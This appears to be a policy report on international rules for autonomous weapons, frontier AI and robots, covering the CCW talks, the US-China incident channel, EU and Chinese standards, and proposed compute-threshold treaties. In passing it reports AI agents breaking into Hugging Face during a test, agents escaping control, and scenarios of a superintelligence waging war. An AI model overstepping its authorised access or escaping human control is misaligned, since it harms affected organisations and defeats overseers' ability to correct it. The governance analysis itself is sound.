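On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). China was one of the nine. The Red Cross also cites the figure of 163, which somewhat overstates support for a treaty because the resolution asked for "an instrument" without saying that it must be binding. At the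 conference, nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

Governments brought very different plans to the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest negotiations.

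| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair, from Peru | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

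The Peruvian plan had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how it was then weakened. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain, and overnight it became "an instrument". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still required the experts to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3.30 a.m. both were gone. Løvold favours a treaty, and outsiders cannot easily check an account of closed meetings. However, the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots'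 pact*.

Under the adopted mandate, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument should set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states can implement them. The experts must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Their report to the 2028 annual meeting will recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

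This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which was only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but any member can block the instrument, the recommendation on its legal form and the decision to adopt it, so the states that resisted binding rules in November can still prevent them.

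### A treaty without the objectors

Governments have overcome this kind of deadlock before by negotiating outside the CCW. In 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. More than 160 eventually joined. Governments did much the same for cluster munitions, adopting a ban at a separate conference in Dublin in May 2008, as the Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Final Document* (2008) records.

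A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and might be ready sooner, because no opponent could veto it. It could also influence states that didn't join. The United States stayed out of the ban on anti-personnel mines but hardly used them for decades. That influence was limited, however, and in 2024 the United States supplied some to Ukraine. Russia, China and India also stayed out, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Barrett's theory predicts this weakness, because a state has little reason to keep to a treaty that its most dangerous neighbour never joined.

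Shaming violators works less well for autonomous weapons than for landmines because violations are harder to prove. A mine is a recognisable object, and the injuries it causes are evidence that somebody laid one. A drone strike may look the same whether a person or software chose the target, and a software update can switch a drone from one to the other. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far humans were involved in an attack.

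Even some governments that want negotiations would rather keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks would deepen divisions.

A possible middle way is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties, now at least 65, call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Panama raised this option in September, and enough states appear to support binding rules to call such a conference. But the conference would still have to decide how to adopt a text, and if it kept to consensus, the same objectors could block the protocol. The General Assembly could instead open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

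A separate treaty would probably be most useful for setting a standard early, before more armies come to depend on weapons that choose human targets. It would restrain its members and might embarrass some states outside it, but it would not protect anyone from the weapons of states that refused to sign.

### How far the lessons reach

The talks show that governments can agree on what a machine does before they agree on what to forbid. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone drafting rules on frontier AI, where definitions are also unsettled. The experts defined autonomous weapons by function rather than by a particular technology, so their definition still applies when a new kind of AI appears. The same approach would suit robots whose abilities change with each update.

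The negotiations have been slow. If members adopted a protocol in 2028, fifteen years would have passed since Heyns's report, and states would still need to ratify it. A forum for fast-moving technology would need either a way to decide without unanimity or a membership small enough to make unanimity realistic. It would also need the states that build the machines to take part, since broad support from other states cannot make up for their absence.

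Governments may nevertheless cooperate more readily on preventing loss of control than they have on autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that works adds to its owner's power, so the owner resists a ban. But a system that escapes human control is useful to no government, so even rivals share an interest in preventing it. The United States and China recognised this in a separate understanding on human control of some military decisions. Rivals may still resist limits on the research that creates the danger, because that research could also give them an advantage.

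The CCW talks also concern only weapons that people choose to deploy in armed conflict. They do not cover a household robot that a hijacker turns on its owner, or an AI agent that breaks into a company during a test. The agreed text makes a commander answerable for an attack, but in the Hugging Face case nobody had ordered one. Limits on where and for how long a machine operates, and the ability to switch it off, would be useful in civilian life too, but only while the machine stays within those limits and the switch works.

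After the conference, the Red Cross called for a ban on unpredictable weapons, arguing in part that AI had shown it might act beyond the control of its developers and users. Such a ban would keep some unreliable systems away from weapons, but it would not address a system that acquired weapons, or other means of doing harm, without anyone deciding to deploy it.

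## Existing rules and talks on frontier AI and civilian robots

The CCW doesn't cover the models that AI companies develop and test, or the robots that factories and households buy. Governments have dealt with these elsewhere. They have mostly agreed to talk about frontier AI, while civilian robots come under firmer rules because robots are machines, and governments have long regulated dangerous machines.

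### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first talks took place in September, around the time of Xi's return visit to Washington, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). By then, OpenAI had admitted that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. U.S. and Chinese economic officials met in New York before the summit and discussed how to share information on AI risks and warn each other early, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

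After the summit, the American and Chinese governments published similar announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The American announcement refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese announcement calls the technology AI.

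American officials use "super intelligence" for AI that already exists, while researchers use it for systems vastly more capable than people. For now the difference is only in wording. But if a treaty on "super intelligence incidents" left the term undefined, a government could argue that the treaty didn't cover a break-in by today's agents.

The word "incident" is just as vague. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer at each end. Neither announcement requires either government to report anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy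 (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, which is still accurate if "agreement" means a binding text.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents.

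Exchanging test methods would help less with the information failures in the bargaining model than exchanging results would, because two governments could run the same test on their own AI models and keep the scores secret. But each would know what the other could measure, and a shared method would make it easier to compare scores later.

The channel deals with a more immediate danger. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, imagines AI agents from one country getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other, and asks how the first government would assure the second that this was not a deliberate attack. A phone call alone might not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also say that its agents had escaped. An early warning could be more believable, because alerting the victim before it noticed anything would give up the surprise that a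 real attacker needs. The first government could also share technical details to help the victim shut the agents out.

A government can give early warning only if it knows about the problem, and in the Medicare case even OpenAI took weeks to notice. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would work much better if each country also required its own companies to watch for such incidents and report them quickly.

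By early December 2026, there was no public report of either government using the channel. Perhaps nothing serious enough had happened, or perhaps the two sides had kept their messages secret. They could show that the channel works by holding a public exercise with an invented incident, which would also force them to decide who answers it.

The Trump administration seems willing to make arrangements with China, its main rival, but not to accept rules from a larger body. In September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On 19 November, Trump was still opposed to worldwide rules, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he announced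 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

According to Barrett's theory, two-party arrangements are also the easiest to sustain. But such an arrangement would have to include something that one party could withhold if the other cheated, and so far the two governments have promised each other little more than talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times.

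### The understanding on military decisions

After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on a limit to military AI. He said humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Voice of America reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

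China's account of the meeting is more general. Xi called for closer communication to prevent security risks from AI and to keep it under human control at all times, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. So the only evidence for the military understanding is one American official's account. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent described a broader understanding that applies to all major military operations.

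The understanding may also be much weaker than it sounds. Suppose a general approves an operation in which 500 drones search a valley and software chooses every target. That might satisfy the understanding, because the operation didn't start without a human. Centrum.cz asks whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike, and the American government hasn't answered. If approval of the whole operation is enough, the understanding would allow many of the weapons that most states want to restrict in the CCW talks.

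Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. He thinks the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies, which gives its officers a reason not to stop and check. He also says experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help the two governments identify the decisions that matter most.

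TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. The lack of monitoring matters least for the gravest decisions, because no leader wants software to start a war by mistake, so each has a reason to keep a person in charge of that choice whatever the other does. Monitoring matters more for fast decisions in battle, such as shooting down missiles, where the side that waits for a human may lose.

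### Agreements among more countries

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research on AI's capabilities and risks. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments, companies and other groups discuss the panel's findings at the Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

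The panel must avoid prescribing policies, the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules for states, and both mandates exclude military AI. The panel could still give governments a common view of the danger, which they now lack. But it relies mainly on others' research and has no right to test unreleased models. The strongest systems matter most, but if companies keep them for internal use, the panel will know less about them than about released models.

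Military AI has its own series of summits. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration. Its principles include human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, testing and risk assessment. The declaration creates no legal duties, but it can influence the armies of the countries that endorsed it. The United States and China did not endorse it. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed a similar document in Seoul in 2024. The drop suggests that even voluntary principles have become harder to agree on, though the documents were not identical.

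The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people whose rights are harmed a way to complain. They must also address risks from private companies, but each state can choose how. The United States signed in 2024, but signing alone doesn't commit a country to carrying out the treaty. China has not signed.

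The convention's exceptions exclude much of the activity that matters for human-machine conflict. It does not apply to national defence, lets states exempt work that protects national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. A security test like OpenAI's might therefore fall outside it, although the research exception doesn't apply where testing could interfere with human rights. The convention aims to protect people from the ways governments and companies use AI, which is a different problem from an AI system acting against its developer's wishes.

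The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing that problem. It requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Further duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028, as Liu notes. Because the law applies to any company that does business in the EU, it works somewhat like an international rule, though the American and Chinese governments never had to accept it. But a developer can avoid it by staying out of the European market, and the law constrains models that a company keeps to itself less.

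### A standard for robots that can fall over

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes, is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep adjusting their balance to stand. A humanoid robot falls over when someone cuts its power, while a welding arm stays where it is.

The standard defines its category by the hazard of falling over because its drafters could not agree on what a humanoid is, according to a talk by Carole Franklin, head of standards at the American trade group A3 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). Robots have different numbers of arms and legs, and some have wheels. The standard will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. This approach has the same advantage as the CCW experts' definition by function, since the standard would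 cover a new design that can fall over without needing an amendment.

More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the text in early 2026. ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month target of about May 2028, which Franklin called fast for a standard. If Chinese factories keep adding humanoids at the current rate, hundreds of thousands could be in use by then.

ISO cannot make anyone follow the standard. Franklin expects companies to comply because customers and regulators will ask for certificates. That incentive is strong for a large exporter but weak for a small company that sells cheap robots in its own country. The standard is for industrial robots, so a humanoid that helps in a kitchen would probably come under a different standard for service robots. Franklin admits that humanoids are on the boundary between industrial and service robots.

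The narrow scope lets engineers from rival countries agree on how a robot should stop without hurting anyone, because no country gains an advantage from a robot that injures people by falling. A separate ISO group has started work on data for training humanoids, which could eventually address the AI model as well as the body.

### Binding rules in Europe and plans in China

Liu notes that the EU Machinery Regulation will apply to robot makers from 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers, importers and distributors of machines in all 27 member states. A machine must be safe to use, and its controls must withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to make it dangerous. If a safety function depends on software that keeps learning, an independent body must assess the machine before it goes on sale.

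The Regulation sets the required result and usually leaves the method to technical standards. If the EU recognises a standard, a maker who follows it can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO 25785-1 could gain legal weight in this way, but its target date is about 16 months after the Regulation starts to apply. Until then, makers of humanoids will have to use more general standards to argue that their machines comply.

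Software updates remain a weak point in the Regulation. Someone who changes a machine substantially after its sale takes on the duties of a manufacturer, and a digital change can count. But the rule covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A manufacturer might describe a new AI model as a planned improvement, even if the model gave a household robot abilities that no inspector had tested.

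Many speakers at a summit in Singapore in May 2026 wanted regulators to monitor robots continuously instead of relying on one certificate before sale, according to MLex (2026). The transport company Grab, which is trying out delivery robots there, said it tests first in simulation and then with a few robots before it uses hundreds, and keeps watching for rare faults afterwards. Records from this testing and monitoring would help an investigator after an accident, but they would not establish who was responsible, because different companies may supply the AI model, the body and the chips, and another may operate the robot.

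China plans its own mandatory standards for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry published plans for nine national standards, which would cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data and ethics, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). The public had until 9 December to comment, and only on whether to start the projects. No finished text exists yet, and each project, once started, has 18 months to produce a draft. The main drafters of the ethics standard include Peking University, a state standards institute and three leading robot makers, UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot.

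The ethics standard would mostly protect users from manipulation and spying. A robot would have to show that it is a robot whenever it is switched on, and get explicit consent before intimate contact, according to Global Times. Its maker would have to encrypt biometric data and limit emotional companionship, and could not design it to encourage emotional dependence. Only a few of these proposals relate to human-machine conflict. The tamper-proof identifier could help investigators trace a hijacked robot to its maker and owner. The standard would also define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators, which could make it clearer who has to repair a security flaw.

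The Chinese drafts would be ready around the middle of 2028, at almost the same time as the ISO standard. According to N1, the Chinese plan does not adopt any existing international standard. No finished international standard for humanoids exists yet, so this isn't proof that China wants separate rules. But if the Chinese and ISO groups work separately until 2028, they may settle on tests that don't match, and by then makers will have invested in meeting one set or the other.

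Liu compares the European and Chinese instruments with voluntary guidance from elsewhere and finds no regulatory vacuum. This judgement is more cautious than that of Perlo and colleagues, who saw a "policy vacuum", but the two look at different things. There are many product safety rules, but none of those Liu lists would give a government regular information about where robots with general-purpose models are working or what they do there. A government would have to ask the makers how many robots could receive a particular hostile update.

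### Export licences and import limits

On 30 November 2026, two days before it published the plans for standards, China announced that exporters will need licences for some legged robots and related parts and software from 29 December. The commerce ministry said the items had military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Global Times. N1 describes the robots as robot dogs. The government will decide which foreign buyers can get the machines, but it has not banned exports.

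The United States restricts some imports. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars passenger cars that use automated driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new models of foreign-made drones. In an article about humanoids, N1 also mentions American steps to limit some imports from China but doesn't name the products.

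Chinese export licences and American import limits can both reduce the risk of a hijacking, but each blocks only one route to it. A Chinese licence may keep a capable robot dog away from an armed group, but it doesn't prevent theft or jailbreaking after the robot leaves China. An American import limit protects against a hostile manufacturer misusing its own updates, the "insider threat" in the RAND paper, but not against criminals who find a flaw in an American robot.

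Import limits may also create a new weakness by making a country depend on fewer makers. If four makers each supply a quarter of its robots, someone who steals one maker's update keys can reach a quarter of them, but if a ban leaves only one maker, the same theft reaches them all. Chinese companies ship nearly all the world's humanoids, so a country that excluded them would have few suppliers left, at least at first. It would also have fewer robots, which would reduce the danger, but it would lose the work those robots could have done.

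China's licences could unintentionally delay security fixes for robots abroad, because they cover some software and a maker might have to check whether an update needs approval. If the check took weeks, robots with a known flaw would stay open to attack in the meantime. To avoid this, the two governments could exempt urgent security fixes without either losing any advantage.

Countries can keep these controls and still share safety rules. Airlines in many countries choose between American and European aircraft that meet common standards, even though the two suppliers compete. Similarly, the United States and China could each refuse the other's robots and still agree on how a humanoid should stop. They may not, because makers have little reason to meet the standards of a country where they can't sell, and engineers in separate markets are less likely to learn about each other's accidents.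 MLex already sees Asian governments diverging, with China focusing on large-scale use, Japan on standards and shared data, and Singapore on trials.

Such trade barriers do very little to prevent loss of control. An AI system that had escaped supervision could use a domestic robot as easily as a foreign one. The barriers might even help such a system if American and Chinese engineers who saw the same strange behaviour in their machines had no way to tell each other. The incident channel could carry such reports if the two governments agreed that it covers robots.

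### Which kinds of conflict the rules cover

In the table below, an instrument covers a kind of conflict if it requires someone to prevent that conflict, or at least helps people notice or limit it. War between humans and AI systems is the only kind that none of the instruments covers. Rules against loss of control make such a war less likely, because a system that people can still correct cannot easily become an opponent. But none of the instruments limits how fast AI systems may gain power, which was the main danger in the bargaining model, or gives them a reason to keep the peace.

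| Instrument | Who has to comply | Accident | Hijacking | Loss of control | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | No legal duty | Warnings | Warnings | Warnings | No |
| US-China military understanding | No legal duty | AI errors in major operations | No | Partly, by keeping a person involved | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Civilian research and advice | Civilian research and advice | Civilian research and advice | No |
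| A Coruña declaration | No legal duty | Testing of military AI | No | Partly, through chains of command | No |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Partly | Partly | Partly, with wide exceptions | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Developers who offer them in the EU | Partly | Security of the model | Evaluation and reduction of risk | No |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Makers who choose it or whose customers demand it | Falls and unsafe stops | No | No | No |
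| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers, importers and distributors | Yes | Protection against tampering | No | No |
| China's planned humanoid standards | Nobody until they take effect | Electrical and mechanical safety | Perhaps, through identifiers | No | No |
| China's export licences | Exporters | No | Partly, by screening buyers | No | No |
| US limits on Chinese cars and foreign drones | Importers and sellers | No | Partly, by excluding some makers | No | No |

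## Proposed treaties and agencies

No existing rules or talks limit how fast AI systems become more powerful, but several proposed agreements would. Proposals range from giving governments shared advice and safety standards to halting the development of more capable AI, for decades if necessary.

### Four kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four institutions that governments could create or build from existing bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on risks and benefits, as the UN's climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to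 advanced models for work on making AI safer.

The UN's scientific panel now does roughly the commission's job. The safety project could help people interpret AI systems, which would reduce information failures, but companies might refuse it access to their models. It might also draw safety researchers away from the frontier laboratories. Sharing advanced AI could reward countries for accepting rules, but a shared general-purpose system might also help someone build a weapon.

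Only the governance organisation would make rules for developers, but states might not join it, because leading in AI brings such large advantages. Ho and colleagues do not resolve this problem, but they suggest that access to jointly developed AI could attract members and that even rival powers might share an interest in safety.

The law professor Simon Chesterman has proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would promote peaceful uses of AI and coordinate governments as they enforced a few global red lines. Chesterman presents the agency as hypothetical and argues that some collective action is necessary because harmful AI will not stay within one country. That is a good reason to have an agency. An objection to the IAEA model is that inspectors can't weigh AI as they can uranium, and the argument for collective action doesn't resolve what they would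 look for instead.

### Where the rules would begin

Most newer proposals would have inspectors look at compute, the processing power that developers use to train a model, which is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. More compute usually produces a more capable model, and inspectors can in principle find the chips that supply it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose rules would apply above training compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed the lowest threshold in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and the campaign group PauseAI proposed the highest. The thresholds differ by a factor of up to 10,000, partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

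The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to be very hard to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but people could keep using existing models.

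A fixed threshold becomes weaker as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without telling anyone. If governments kept lowering the threshold, they would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI's plan would instead ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheating easier to hide. MIRI thinks that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

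Even this plan, if it had taken effect just before the attack on Hugging Face, would not have prevented it, because OpenAI had already trained the models. Scher and colleagues accept that once a trained system can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments must also control how people run it. They cite this as a reason to stop early, since such controls would be more intrusive.

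Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would forbid much less than MIRI's ceiling. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would set and revise a threshold above which developers would need audits of their models, security and management. The institutes would also test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, and governments would have to ensure a pause if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. The bargaining model supports limiting the size of each increase in power, and this treaty comes closer to that than MIRI's ceiling does.

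The weakness of a conditional treaty is that it depends on immature tests. AISI has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A bad result is also hard to interpret, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues reply that a developer would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable, perhaps with a structured safety argument like those used in other high-risk industries. Doubt would then count against the developer, at least on paper. But an institute under pressure from its own government might be easy to convince, and other countries would often have to rely on its judgment, because only the home institute may have the clearance to examine a model closely. Aviation regulators relied on one another in the same way before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

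*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating AI according to risk instead of compute. States would first agree on general aims in a framework convention, then negotiate a separate protocol for each problem, starting with safety. Under the safety protocol, national law would govern AI that posed negligible global risk, and AI that posed a manageable risk would need a licence. If the risk was higher but still tolerable, only a joint international laboratory could develop the system. Nobody could develop AI that posed an unacceptable risk.

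A joint laboratory would end the race between companies, but ownership by several governments would not make a misaligned system safer. Scholefield and colleagues would apply their rules to such a laboratory too. Cass-Beggs and colleagues agree that it would sometimes have to hold back.

The bigger difficulty with these proposals is that nobody can yet measure the risk that determines a system's tier. The proposals would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, which would also give developers a reason to improve the science. If estimates of a new model's chance of causing catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the council would have to act on the 1 in 100 estimate and would probably ban the model. For comparison, nuclear plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. In practice, the people who judged which estimates were reasonable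 would control what developers could build.

### Who would decide and enforce

Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit other powerful states later. Miotti and Wasil want a UN treaty whose members would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a political council, a scientific commission, an enforcement agency and a body to settle disputes, in addition to the joint laboratory. They want a globally representative process, although a core group could adopt the safety protocol first.

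China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends a system centred on the UN. Most of its writing group worked at Chinese institutions.

The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that a small council would decide faster. But MIRI's council would begin with the two countries most able to break the agreement, and each would have to judge complaints against itself. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting each government use its own intelligence services to verify compliance.

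A small membership also leaves other countries free to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. *Global, selective, or both?* similarly argues that when one country decides to build AI weapons, others have a reason to follow. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly all other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions on those that refuse.

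If a country or group kept working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work. This resembles deterrence through sabotage, except that the limit would be agreed, so every government would know in advance what would provoke it. The plan also relies on export controls on chips, which the World Internet Conference's report criticises as zero-sum thinking. China would have to help impose these controls on others even though its own experts object to them.

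The conditional treaty makes governments responsible for stopping developers, but its listed provisions include no penalty for a government that refuses. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives. They cite an earlier proposal under which countries that met common standards would restrict trade in AI products with countries that didn't, similar to the threat against non-members in the ozone treaty. Under the framework convention, the agency would recommend penalties, and the council could impose sanctions.

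MIRI's plan would give governments considerable power over their own citizens, since they would track chips and researchers and decide which questions scientists could study. As safeguards, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, oversight by several countries and openness. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument applies only if somebody could control it, which they consider unlikely. Their case therefore depends mainly on the danger of extinction, and someone who thinks that danger is very low has good reason to reject the plan.

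They also concede that the political will for a halt does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later. The US-China incident channel would fit the first stage, though neither government has presented it as a step towards a halt.

### A peace treaty to restrain superintelligence

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguish a war that a state wages using a superintelligence from one that a superintelligence wages for itself. Only the second is a war between people and machines, but the first could lead to it if the superintelligence turned on the state.

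*Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes a treaty whose members would commit to lasting peace and accept at least one of five protocols. The first would forbid nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including war that uses superintelligence. The second would forbid conventional war between states, and the third would forbid declaring that a state of war exists. The last two would commit members to negotiate an end to their existing international and internal wars. The treaty would take effect once 40 states had ratified it. The UN could respond to breaches with sanctions and, under the first two protocols, with armed force.

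Draper hopes the treaty would influence a superintelligence as well as states. Developers might design the system to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. A widely ratified peace treaty would then be evidence that humanity wanted peace, and the system might hesitate if its government ordered it to conquer the world. It might also care about its standing among states. Draper draws on research showing that Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions partly from self-interest and partly to be seen as civilised. He also suggests inviting a young superintelligence to sign the treaty.

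A machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. Draper's argument works best for a system that already cares about human wishes or its own reputation, and making a system care is much of the alignment problem. A machine could sign a treaty without giving anything up, so its signature would not solve the commitment problem either. The machine could also observe how states treat such promises. The UN Charter already requires states to refrain from force, yet Draper cites a list of 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people.

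Condemnation might not deter a state that expected to dominate the world. The United States and China, the states most likely to build a superintelligence, could also veto any Security Council action against themselves. Draper answers that a clear breach would turn world opinion against the violator and provoke the most resistance. He claims only that the treaty would partly constrain war, and he sees little hope if a superintelligence views the world purely as a struggle for power. Carayannis and Draper (2023), in *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, consider it probably inevitable that governments will make a superintelligence serve national aims, which might lead a rival to attack first.

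The treaty could do more good before anyone builds a superintelligence, by reducing enmity between rivals. In the race model, lower enmity always reduced the risk of disaster. But states willing to sign a serious peace treaty may already have less enmity, so it is hard to say how much the treaty itself would reduce it.

### Whether the proposals reach robots

| Proposal | Main rule | Who decides | Response to violations | Conflict it addresses | Effect on robots |
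|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Safety standards, perhaps with monitoring | Governments, perhaps with companies and other groups | Not settled | Accident, misuse and loss of control | Through the AI model |
| International AI agency | A few global red lines | States, with the agency coordinating | States enforce the red lines | Depends on the red lines | Depends on the red lines |
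| Conditional treaty | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes | Governments stop the developer | Misuse and loss of control | Through the AI model |
| Framework convention and safety protocol | Licence, joint laboratory or ban, according to risk | Political council with scientific advice | Sanctions | Misuse and loss of control | Through the AI model |
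| MIRI's halt | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and limits on research | United States and China at first | Sanctions, then disruption | Loss of control and war | Through the AI model, with an exemption for self-driving cars |
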